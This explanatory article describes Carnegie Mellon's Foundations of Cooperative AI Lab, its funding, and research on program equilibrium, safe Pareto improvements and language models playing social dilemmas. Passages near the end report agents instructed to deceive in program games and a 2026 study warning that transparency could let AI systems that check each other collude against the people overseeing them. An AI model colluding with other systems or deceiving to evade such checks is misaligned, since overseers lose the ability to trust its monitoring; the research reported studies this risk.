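# The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon: program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements

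## The lab, its funding and the problem it studies

The Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) is a research group in the Computer Science Department of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Its members work on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. They focus on situations where the parties are AI systems acting for people or firms. Such a system differs from a human negotiator in ways that matter to the mathematics, because others can read its code, copy it, or run it in advance to see what it will do. The lab aims to develop a game theory fit for what the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* call "advanced, autonomous AI agents", and above all one that helps them cooperate.

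### People

Vincent Conitzer directs the lab. He received his PhD from Carnegie Mellon in 2006 and was a professor of computer science, economics and philosophy at Duke University when the funders committed their money in 2021. Carnegie Mellon's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* (February 2022) announced that he would return that autumn to lead the new lab. He is also Head of Technical AI Engagement at the University of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI (Carnegie Mellon, *Vincent Conitzer*).

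The idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off, is older than the lab. Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld were at Duke when they wrote their 2021 paper on it. A journal version followed in 2022.

Oesterheld became the lab's assistant director while working on his PhD at Carnegie Mellon. He has since finished the degree and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, he tries to improve how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify. Other researchers now publish under the lab's name, including Emanuel Tewolde, one of Conitzer's PhD students, and Ratip Emin Berker. Tewolde is a lead author of two papers that have large language models play classic games, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde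 and colleagues, 2026). Berker is a co-author of the second.

### Funding

The lab was founded with two gifts. One was $500,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a London charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people. This was the charity's first major grant. The charity lists the term as 2021 to 2025 and describes the purpose as learning how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems". The grant also covers workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme.

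The larger gift, $3 million, came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit in Basel, Switzerland. The wiki entry *Polaris Ventures* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates that commitment to September 2021. The nonprofit changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and is now called Macroscopic Ventures. In May 2021 it had also pledged $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation as the charity's initial funding. Both of the lab's founding gifts therefore trace largely to one donor. The Cooperative AI Foundation also lists Jesse Clifton, a Macroscopic grantmaking officer, among its trustees and Conitzer among its advisers.

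According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, Macroscopic's priorities are to reduce existential risks from conflict (which includes cooperative AI), prevent catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical actors, and improve the welfare of AI systems. Macroscopic gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* also lists animal welfare as a priority and gives a figure of up to $100 million a year for grants and investments combined.

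Some of those investments went into AI development. Under its original name, the nonprofit joined the $124 million Series A that Anthropic (2021), the developer of the Claude models, announced in May 2021. It also took part in Anthropic's $580 million Series B. Neither announcement includes how much the nonprofit invested. The lab's main donor has therefore had a financial interest in an AI company as well as an interest in AI safety. Much of the lab's output consists of theorems, which readers can check for themselves, so any influence would more likely be on the choice of topics.

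Funding after 2025 is harder to trace. In August 2026, Kundu, Tewolde and their co-authors thanked the Cooperative AI Foundation, Macroscopic Ventures and a donor-advised fund of Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's Series A. They gave no amounts or dates, so the support could be new or left over from the founding gifts. There is no documented renewal of either gift. In 2026 the foundation, together with Google DeepMind and other partners, opened a call for up to $10 million of research on interacting AI agents, but there is no record of an award to the lab from that call.

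### When well-designed agents produce bad results

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the lab's programme. It starts from the "flash crash" of 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent in a very short time and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. Conitzer (2023) gives a smaller example in a talk with the same title. Two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a book about the genetics of flies. One program set its price at about 0.99 times the competitor's, and the other at about 1.27 times. Each full round of updates raised both prices by about a quarter, and the book reached $24 million before anyone stepped in.

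The booksellers' programs were crude, and better ones would have avoided the spiral. The lab studies cases in which every agent does its job well and the result is still bad. Describing these cases requires a few ideas from game theory.

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player values that outcome, counting everything the player cares about. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In each cell below, the first number is the payoff of the player who chooses the row.

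| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Cooperation is therefore strictly dominated, meaning that it does worse than some other action whatever the other players do. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Neither player alone can move them from 1 each to 3 each. That move would be a Pareto improvement, which is a change that leaves no player worse off and, in the strict sense, at least one better off.

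This problem can arise even between agents that aren't selfish in the ordinary sense. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two charitable funds with $10,000 each to give away. Both value work against global warming at 2 units per dollar, whichever fund pays for it. Each also values clean streets in its own town at 3 units per dollar, but doesn't value clean streets in the other town. Each fund counts 30,000 units of good if both pay for streets and 40,000 if both pay for climate work. If only one pays for streets, it counts 50,000 and the other counts 20,000. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds pay for streets.

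Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and in the agenda paper's most striking example it is nearly the worst possible outcome. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each picks a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and humanity cares only about this overall quality. Each agent's payoff is the overall quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower quality, or 2 if the two agents tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 6 plus 4, which is 10. At any tie above 0, an agent gains by dropping one level, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2 and the service is worthless.

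Economists know this game as the Traveler's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld use it to argue that aligning each AI system with human goals may not be enough. They point out that adding more quality levels can make the misalignment as small as one likes, although the bonus of 4 looks large next to a scale of 7. The example does require agents that pursue even the smallest gains in their own payoff. An agent satisfied with 9 out of 10 would keep choosing the highest quality level.

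Current language models do pursue their own payoff, at least when a researcher tells them to. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four one-shot social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Traveler's Dilemma. The modern models all defected, usually every time. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and less in a game about contributing to a common pool. Kundu and colleagues tested a newer set of nine models, and eight of them almost always defected in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma. Because these experiments made points the goal, they are weaker evidence of how a deployed assistant would act when its user has asked for something vaguer.

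### Repetition, and the trouble with several equilibria

Game theorists usually explain real-world cooperation by repetition. Suppose the players meet again and again, and value a payoff in the next round at a fraction γ of the same payoff now. Each plays "grim trigger", cooperating until someone defects and then defecting forever. With the payoffs above, a player who defects gains 2 immediately (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). The later losses are worth 2γ/(1 − γ) today, which at least equals the gain when γ is at least 1/2, so sufficiently patient players can cooperate in equilibrium.

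Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that this is enough. They note that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation through repetition can also be brittle. In a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer, where news of a defection travels through a social network, a gradual change in the parameters can abruptly take the group from everyone being able to sustain cooperation to no one being able to. Repetition also creates many equilibria, from permanent defection to permanent cooperation, and the theory provides no way to choose among them.

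The game of Chicken is the simplest case of that last difficulty. Two drivers race towards each other, and each either swerves or goes straight.

| | Other swerves | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Dare** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

Neither action is dominated, because daring is better against a driver who swerves (5 rather than 3) and swerving is better against one who dares (1 rather than −9). The game has two pure equilibria, in which each player takes one action for certain. In one, the row driver dares and the other swerves, and in the second the roles are reversed. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other swerves.

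There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let *p* be the probability that the other driver dares. On average, daring yields 5(1 − *p*) − 9*p* = 5 − 14*p*, and swerving yields 3(1 − *p*) + *p* = 3 − 2*p*. A driver will randomise only if the two are equal, which gives *p* = 1/6. Both drivers dare with that probability, so they crash 1 time in 36. Each gets 2⅔ on average, a little less than the 3 they would get if both always swerved. But always swerving is not an equilibrium, because either driver would gain by daring.

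Each driver's chance of daring is the gain from daring against a driver who swerves (here 2), divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from daring against a driver who dares (here 10). In the version that Kundu and colleagues use, the gain is 1 and the loss is 9, so each driver dares 1 time in 10 and they crash 1 time in 100. Making the crash worse lowers the chance that it happens, but never to zero.

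When a game has several equilibria, the problem of which one the players will play is called equilibrium selection. An economist who only wants to predict behaviour can list all the equilibria, but Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that someone who builds AI agents needs them to arrive at the same one. If each agent picks the equilibrium that suits it best, the result may not be an equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, both drivers would dare and each would get −9. Learning does not reliably solve the problem, since in experiments with standard learning algorithms on repeated games, the agents tend to settle into mutual defection even where cooperative equilibria exist. Calculating the best Nash equilibrium is also difficult, because the problem is NP-hard for two-player games, meaning that no known method is fast on every instance.

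Safe Pareto improvements are the lab's answer to the narrower question of how to make everyone better off without first settling which equilibrium the players would reach.

### What changes when the players are software

Most of this theory was developed for human players, whose thoughts are private and who each exist in only one copy. Conitzer and Oesterheld's premise is that neither need be true of an AI agent. Two funds might both run open-source software, perhaps because donors demand it, so that each fund's program can read the other's before acting. This makes program equilibrium possible, in which programs decide whether to cooperate based on each other's code. Several people might also use copies of one agent, which then plays against itself and has reason to expect its opponent to choose as it does. Philosophers call such cases Newcomb-like problems. A market regulator could also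 run copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange and fine the ones that misbehave, which gives any agent that cannot tell the simulation from the real market a reason to behave well in both.

Each of these possibilities creates a problem. Two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish. An agent that may be a simulation has to estimate the probability that it is one, and philosophers disagree about how to do that. Conitzer has warned, in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*, that researchers who take this approach must give up many of their intuitions about games, decisions and even how to form beliefs.

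Making AI agents better at cooperating could also do harm. Pricing programs that learn to cooperate with one another act as a cartel at customers' expense, and Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that cooperation between AI agents is undesirable in some settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation raises a related worry that an agent able to commit to a fair agreement can also commit to a threat. In the game of Chicken, a driver who can prove that the steering wheel is locked gets a payoff of 5, because the other driver does best to swerve and take 1.

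## Program equilibrium and other commitment devices

A commitment device binds a player in advance to act in a stated way. A driver who locks the steering wheel, for example, is committed to one action whatever the other driver does. That kind of commitment doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who promises to cooperate unconditionally invites the other to defect. A conditional promise, such as "I will cooperate if you will," is more useful. But if both players promise only that, it isn't obvious that either has promised anything. Published code can give such promises a precise meaning.

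### Programs that compare code

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other programs' source code and then chooses an action for its player. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) traces the setting to McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998). Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the setting its name. Tennenholtz started from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

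The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Suppose both players submit it in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. The codes match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits any other program instead, the opponent's program defects and that player gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a program equilibrium, even though the players meet only once.

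Tennenholtz extended this to games with any number of players. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1. Tennenholtz's folk theorem is that players can get a set of payoffs in a program equilibrium if and only if some set of strategies produces those payoffs and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. In the proof, everyone submits the same program, which contains each player's strategy and, for each player, the strategies the others use to punish that player. If one player's code differs, the other programs carry out the punishment for that player.

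The theorem allows many equilibria, including unequal ones. Suppose one program always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 percent of the time. The first player gets 1.8 on average and the second gets 3.8. Both get more than 1, so this outcome is an equilibrium, just as 3 each is. Code comparison makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to settle on which equilibrium their programs will enforce.

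The players also have to agree on the code character by character. In an interview with Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld points out that one player might type an extra space, or write "if the codes differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which is the same rule in different words. The comparison then fails, both programs defect, and each player gets 1. Players who can talk beforehand can exchange the file, but this is much harder for firms that write complicated agents independently, perhaps years apart.

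### Proof and simulation

Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced the comparison with a search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with the program. The program cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. Stray spaces in the code no longer matter, but the reasoning seems circular when two copies meet, since each copy's action depends on the other's.

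Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This reasoning can itself be proved from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem the statement is provable, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the argument still works when the programs search only for proofs up to a certain length, if that length is large enough. The same reasoning can also lead to mutual defection. As Oesterheld explains to Filan, two programs that defect if they can prove the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect.

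The proof-based approach is limited in practice because some programs are very hard to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a large neural network, where it may be impossible to find a proof about the output. Many of the AI agents that motivate this research are large neural networks.

A program can simulate an opponent and copy the opponent's move without understanding how it works, even if it is a neural network. But if both programs do this, they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) fixed this with a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

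When two copies meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level, the program stops simulating with probability ε, so the chain ends after (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every program above it copies that move, so both players always get 3.

Could a player do better by submitting something else? A program that always defects meets cooperation with probability ε and defection otherwise, so it earns 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. This is below 3 whenever ε is below 1/2. However, a program that defects only occasionally is harder to deter. Suppose it cooperates with probability *q*. The simulated copy receives the same input as the real one, so it can't behave well only when someone is checking. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *c* = ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the deviating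 player's average payoff is

3*qc* + (1 − *q*)(5*c* + 1 − *c*) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

The payoff at *q* = 1 is 3, and the slope there is 1 − 3ε. Because the curve bends downward, full cooperation is the best reply exactly when ε is at most 1/3. When ε is 0.4, a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 from full cooperation, while a constant defector gets 2.6.

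With a smaller ε, Oesterheld's program is less exploitable but takes longer to run. At ε = 0.01, a constant defector earns 1.04 against it, and two copies of the program go through 99 nested simulations on average. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the computation.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) also proved that his program and the proof-based one cooperate with each other despite their different designs, and that the pair is an equilibrium. But he acknowledges to Filan that "robust" is still an informal term, which nobody has turned into a formal solution concept like Nash equilibrium.

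Filan objects that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 3 when it could have earned 5. Oesterheld agrees that someone trying to win a tournament should exploit such programs, since most of them are probably mistakes. He is less sure about doing so against a sophisticated opponent, who might be choosing at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that first checks how others treat unconditional cooperators.

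### Three players, and why they need shared randomness

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, and each of those simulations starts two more. The expected number of simulations is 2(1 − ε) at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on, growing without limit when ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues calculate that the process then has at most an ε/(1 − ε) chance of ever finishing, or one in nine when ε = 0.1.

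Simulating one opponent at random is enough in some games, including a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where a defection punishes everyone. It doesn't work when a player has to punish a specific opponent, because a program that simulates player 2 and finds a defection can't determine whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by making all the simulations stop together. They assume every program can read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on the same list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on. Each simulated program has a smaller count, so it plays as if it were in an earlier round of a repeated game. The simulations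 therefore can't nest deeper than the original count. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

The programs can now respond to a whole simulated history, whereas Oesterheld's original could respond only to the opponent's last move. This restores the folk theorem almost completely. Any achievable payoffs that give every player strictly more than the minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium if ε is small enough.

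This approach creates a new need for coordination, because the proof assumes that everyone uses the same list and the same ε. The programs also have to punish opponents that use private random numbers. If players choose different values of ε, their programs still stop, but the game no longer corresponds to a repeated game. Agreeing on a public source of random numbers still requires less coordination than agreeing on every character of the code.

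Without a shared list, each program has to feed its own random numbers into its simulations. A simulation then samples the opponent's behavior, which may differ from what the opponent does in the actual game. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a trust game, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 either keeps everything (greedy) or returns $4 (fair). Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated player is fair. If player 2's program is greedy with probability *q*, player 2 gets (1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*) on average. At *q* = 1/4 this is $2.25, which beats the $2 from always being fair. If player 1's program instead simulates twice and sends the money only if both runs are fair, player 2's average payoff is (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which never exceeds $2.

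Extra samples aren't enough in every game, as Cooper and colleagues prove with a game in which three pirates share 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects gets 14 and leaves the cooperators with nothing, but only two can succeed at this, and lower-numbered pirates have priority. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two do, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but a single lawyer can't stop a defector. Two pirates can therefore limit the third to 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which everyone cooperates and gets 10. The difficulty is that the two pirates punishing a defector must hire their lawyers at the same time.

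The proof assigns each program a time step, which is how deep its simulations go on its own random numbers. If a pirate defects only at time step *t* or later, the others can detect the defection only when their own time step is at least *t* + 1. Let *t* be the largest number for which pirate 1's time step is at least *t* with probability *p* ≥ 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects exactly when its time step is at least *t*.

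If the others respond by defecting too, pirate 1 has priority and still gets 14 at least three quarters of the time. That is worth at least 10.5, so the punishment fails. The others must therefore use lawyers, since mixing the two responses works no better. Suppose pirate 3 always notices the defection and pirate 2 notices with probability *s*. Pirate 1 then gains 4 with probability *p*(1 − *s*), when pirate 2 doesn't notice, and loses 1 with probability *s*. Deterring pirate 1 requires *s* ≥ 4*p*(1 − *s*), and since *p* is at least 3/4, *s* must be at least 3/4. So pirate 2's time step must reach *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.

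Now suppose pirate 2 defects in those cases instead. By the same argument, pirate 1's time step must reach *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4. But *t* was the largest number for which that was true. This contradiction rules out full cooperation for any programs that learn about each other only by simulation, under a mild condition that prevents them from refusing to halt as a punishment. Cooper and colleagues do obtain a folk theorem without shared randomness for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

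### Partial transparency and adjustable parameters

All these programs have full access to one another. Real agents may know only that they come from the same company, or may be able to query each other without seeing the code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) model these cases by giving each program a belief, a probability for each program the opponent might have submitted. The model reduces to an ordinary program game if the belief always identifies the opponent's program, and to the original game if the belief never changes.

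In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments published in November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged in a simulated population where successful programs spread. They see this as a danger because some safety methods rely on AI systems to check one another, and systems that cooperated with each other in that setting would be colluding against the people in charge. The results give designers of such methods a reason to limit what the systems can learn about each other.

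In *Parametric Open Source Games* (June 2026), Todorov, ten Napel and Müller replaced code with adjustable numbers, which is closer to how neural networks learn. Each player chooses a number θ and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction increases its own payoff. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own θ plus γ times the opponent's θ, so the coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number.

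If both players start by cooperating half the time and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player loses 1.5 per unit increase in its own probability of cooperating and gains 3.5 per unit increase in the opponent's. Raising θ increases both probabilities, the opponent's by γ times as much, so it increases the player's payoff when 3.5γ is greater than 1.5. Selfish learning therefore moves towards cooperation when γ is above 3/7.

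This threshold applies only to the first steps from that starting point. More importantly, the model imposes the coupling from outside, so a player can't choose to ignore the opponent. When Todorov and colleagues let the learning process adjust the coupling as well, it reached high payoffs if it started above the threshold, but did not reliably find cooperation if it started with no coupling.

### Language models, mediators and contracts

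Language models can write and read code, so researchers can now test program games with them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (December 2025), Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models were o4-mini, GPT-4o Mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Kimi K2, Mistral Small and three versions of Qwen 2.5.

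OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 88.0 percent correct when the strategies' names were hidden. It still scored 84.2 percent after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just recognising famous strategies. Mistral Small scored 40.2 percent when it answered directly and 79.7 percent when it reasoned step by step. Programs that act at random were harder to predict, which matters for methods like Oesterheld's. Current models would probably do better than these 2025 ones.

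In the second part of the study, Kimi K2 agents wrote programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a new program ten times, after seeing the opponent's previous one, and every program played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but did not substantially outscore their opponents. Because the agents met repeatedly, ordinary retaliation could also have deterred exploitation, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of readable code.

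Other commitment devices don't require anyone to read a program. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* counts legal contracts among them, since each party commits to honour the contract if the other does. A mediator is a third party that acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can see in advance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player then gets 3 if both delegate, and a player who backs out gets at most 1. The code-comparing program creates the same incentive but requires matching code.

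A payment contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both players agree that anyone who defects pays the other 3. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 2 rather than 5, and cooperating against a defector yields 3 rather than 0. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. The players must be able to transfer payoffs, and both must accept the contract, because earlier theoretical work showed that unilateral promises of payment don't produce cooperation in this game.

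CoopEval, the April 2026 study in which most models defected in one-shot dilemmas, also compared these devices. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning), GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B in every combination, recording more than 50,000 decisions. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed their own designs and voted on which to use. In the repeated games, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and the models saw the results of the last three rounds.

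The scores below are averages over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the better-scoring models become more common.

| Device | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.23 | not measured |
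| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Payment contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts did best in the mixed population, partly because weaker models handled them more easily, although the margins of error for mediation and repetition overlap. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, and GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation compared with 0.45 under contracts. Claude scored higher under mediation (0.86) than under contracts (0.56), where Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Selection reduced the share of models that defected or failed to delegate, which removed most of these differences.

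The low scores for reputation are striking because the devices are equally powerful in theory. Tewolde and colleagues proved that mediation, contracts, repetition and the fuller form of reputation can each sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game, as long as the repeated versions are likely enough to continue. But under every one of these devices, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to turn down the contract or mediator and defect.

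## Safe Pareto improvements: how they work and what limits them

Contracts, mediators and programs that read each other's code can hold players to a good outcome once the players have agreed on one. Agreeing is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both players expect mutual defection otherwise. It is harder in Chicken if each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, since each then expects a payoff of 5 and no outcome gives both of them 5. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for agreements that even these players could accept, because no player ends up worse off than they would have been in the original game, however it would have gone.

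### The Demand Game

Their main example involves two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each can demand the desert or refrain, with or without a military. In the payoff table, Aliceland chooses the row.

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
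| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so arming is better whatever the other country does. Both therefore arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left. These form a game of Chicken in which the countries go to war if both make demands.

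Each parliament delegates the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. The representatives might avoid war, but the parliaments don't know how likely that is. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both parliaments tell their representatives to stay unarmed, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were war. The representatives then act on these payoffs:

| | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
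|---|---|---|
| **Demand, unarmed** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A parliament could make its representative care about these numbers by basing the representative's pay on them. The representatives should then bargain just as they would have with armies, but where they would have started a war, they now both make unarmed demands, which are harmless and give each country 1.

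The scheme depends on the representatives treating a harmless clash as if it were a war. If the parliaments only banned armies, each representative would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. Both would demand it, and each country would get 1. A country that would otherwise have won the desert and got 2 would be worse off and could refuse the deal. When the representatives still fear a clash, that country still gets 2.

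The armed game has a symmetric equilibrium in which each side demands a quarter of the time, so war breaks out 1 time in 16. If the representatives play this equilibrium, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't need to know any of these probabilities to accept the deal.

### What the argument assumes and what it proves

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) on a game is a new game whose outcome is certain to be at least as good for every player as the outcome of the original game would have been. The SPI is strict if at least one player has some chance of doing better. Both comparisons use the players' real payoffs, even if the players give their representatives different ones.

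Since the representatives play only one of the two games, this certainty has to come from assumptions about how their play in one game relates to their play in another. Oesterheld and Conitzer make two:

- Representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and removing those actions doesn't change how they play. This reduces the Demand Game to its four armed outcomes. It may fail if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly.
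- Representatives play isomorphic games alike, once they have removed dominated actions. Isomorphic games are the same except for the names of actions and the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. This links each armed outcome to its unarmed counterpart.

To show that the assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives who each own an infinitely long book. Each page describes a game that has no dominated actions and recommends a move, and no two pages describe isomorphic games. A representative who removes dominated actions, finds the matching page and follows its advice satisfies both assumptions.

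Their central theorem is that a new game is an SPI exactly when there is a valid mapping from outcomes of the old game to outcomes of the new one that are at least as good for everyone. In the Demand Game, the mapping sends war to the harmless clash and leaves the other payoffs unchanged.

They also prove that players can reach any SPI in a program equilibrium if default play gives each player at least the minimax payoff. In the Demand Game, each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives a matching one; otherwise its representative arms and demands. A country that backs out then gets at most 0, the least it can get under the SPI, so neither gains by backing out.

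Under the two assumptions, deciding whether an SPI exists is NP-complete even with two players. After removing dominated actions, one has to map the remaining game into the original so that every outcome maps to one at least as good, and the number of possible mappings grows quickly. The problem takes only polynomial time if the players can invent symbolic actions and attach any mixture of the original outcomes to them. They then only need to replace one possible outcome with another that is better for one player and no worse for the rest. To do this, they must know which outcomes are possible. Replacing an outcome must also leave the other payoffs unchanged, which may not hold in Chicken if drivers win admiration by running a real risk.

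Insisting on safety can rule out good deals. In another of their examples, the representatives are equally likely to end up with payoffs of 4 and 0 or 0 and 4. A third outcome would give both players 3, which is better than each player's average of 2. But no SPI can move them there, because whoever would have got 4 would lose 1.

### When only one player can commit

In the Demand Game, both countries must change their instructions, but sometimes a commitment by one player is enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that each choose between two projects while sharing a resource. Robot 1 can steal the resource or use it properly, and robot 2 can control access tightly or leave it free. Stealing is always better for robot 1's owner, so robot 2 controls access tightly. The robots must still choose projects, and their owners prefer different ones.

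| Projects chosen by robots 1 and 2 | Stealing and tight control | Proper use and free access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| 2 and 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |

Robot 1's owner forbids it to steal and makes it value the outcomes in the right-hand column as it would have valued those in the left-hand column. Robot 2 no longer has a reason to control access. Robot 2's owner's payoff rises by exactly 1 in every row, so the choice of project has the same structure as before and robot 2 needs no new instructions. Both owners gain at least 1 in every case.

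Robot 1's owner could instead commit the robot to project 2 without stealing, and get 5 if robot 2 went along. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may resist such pressure, out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation. It has no similar reason to resist a change that also benefits it.

### Promises that others can check

All of these schemes require a player to prove what its representative is trying to achieve, which is hard when the decision happens inside someone's head. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) therefore studied promises that others can see being broken, so that courts or the players' reputations can enforce them.

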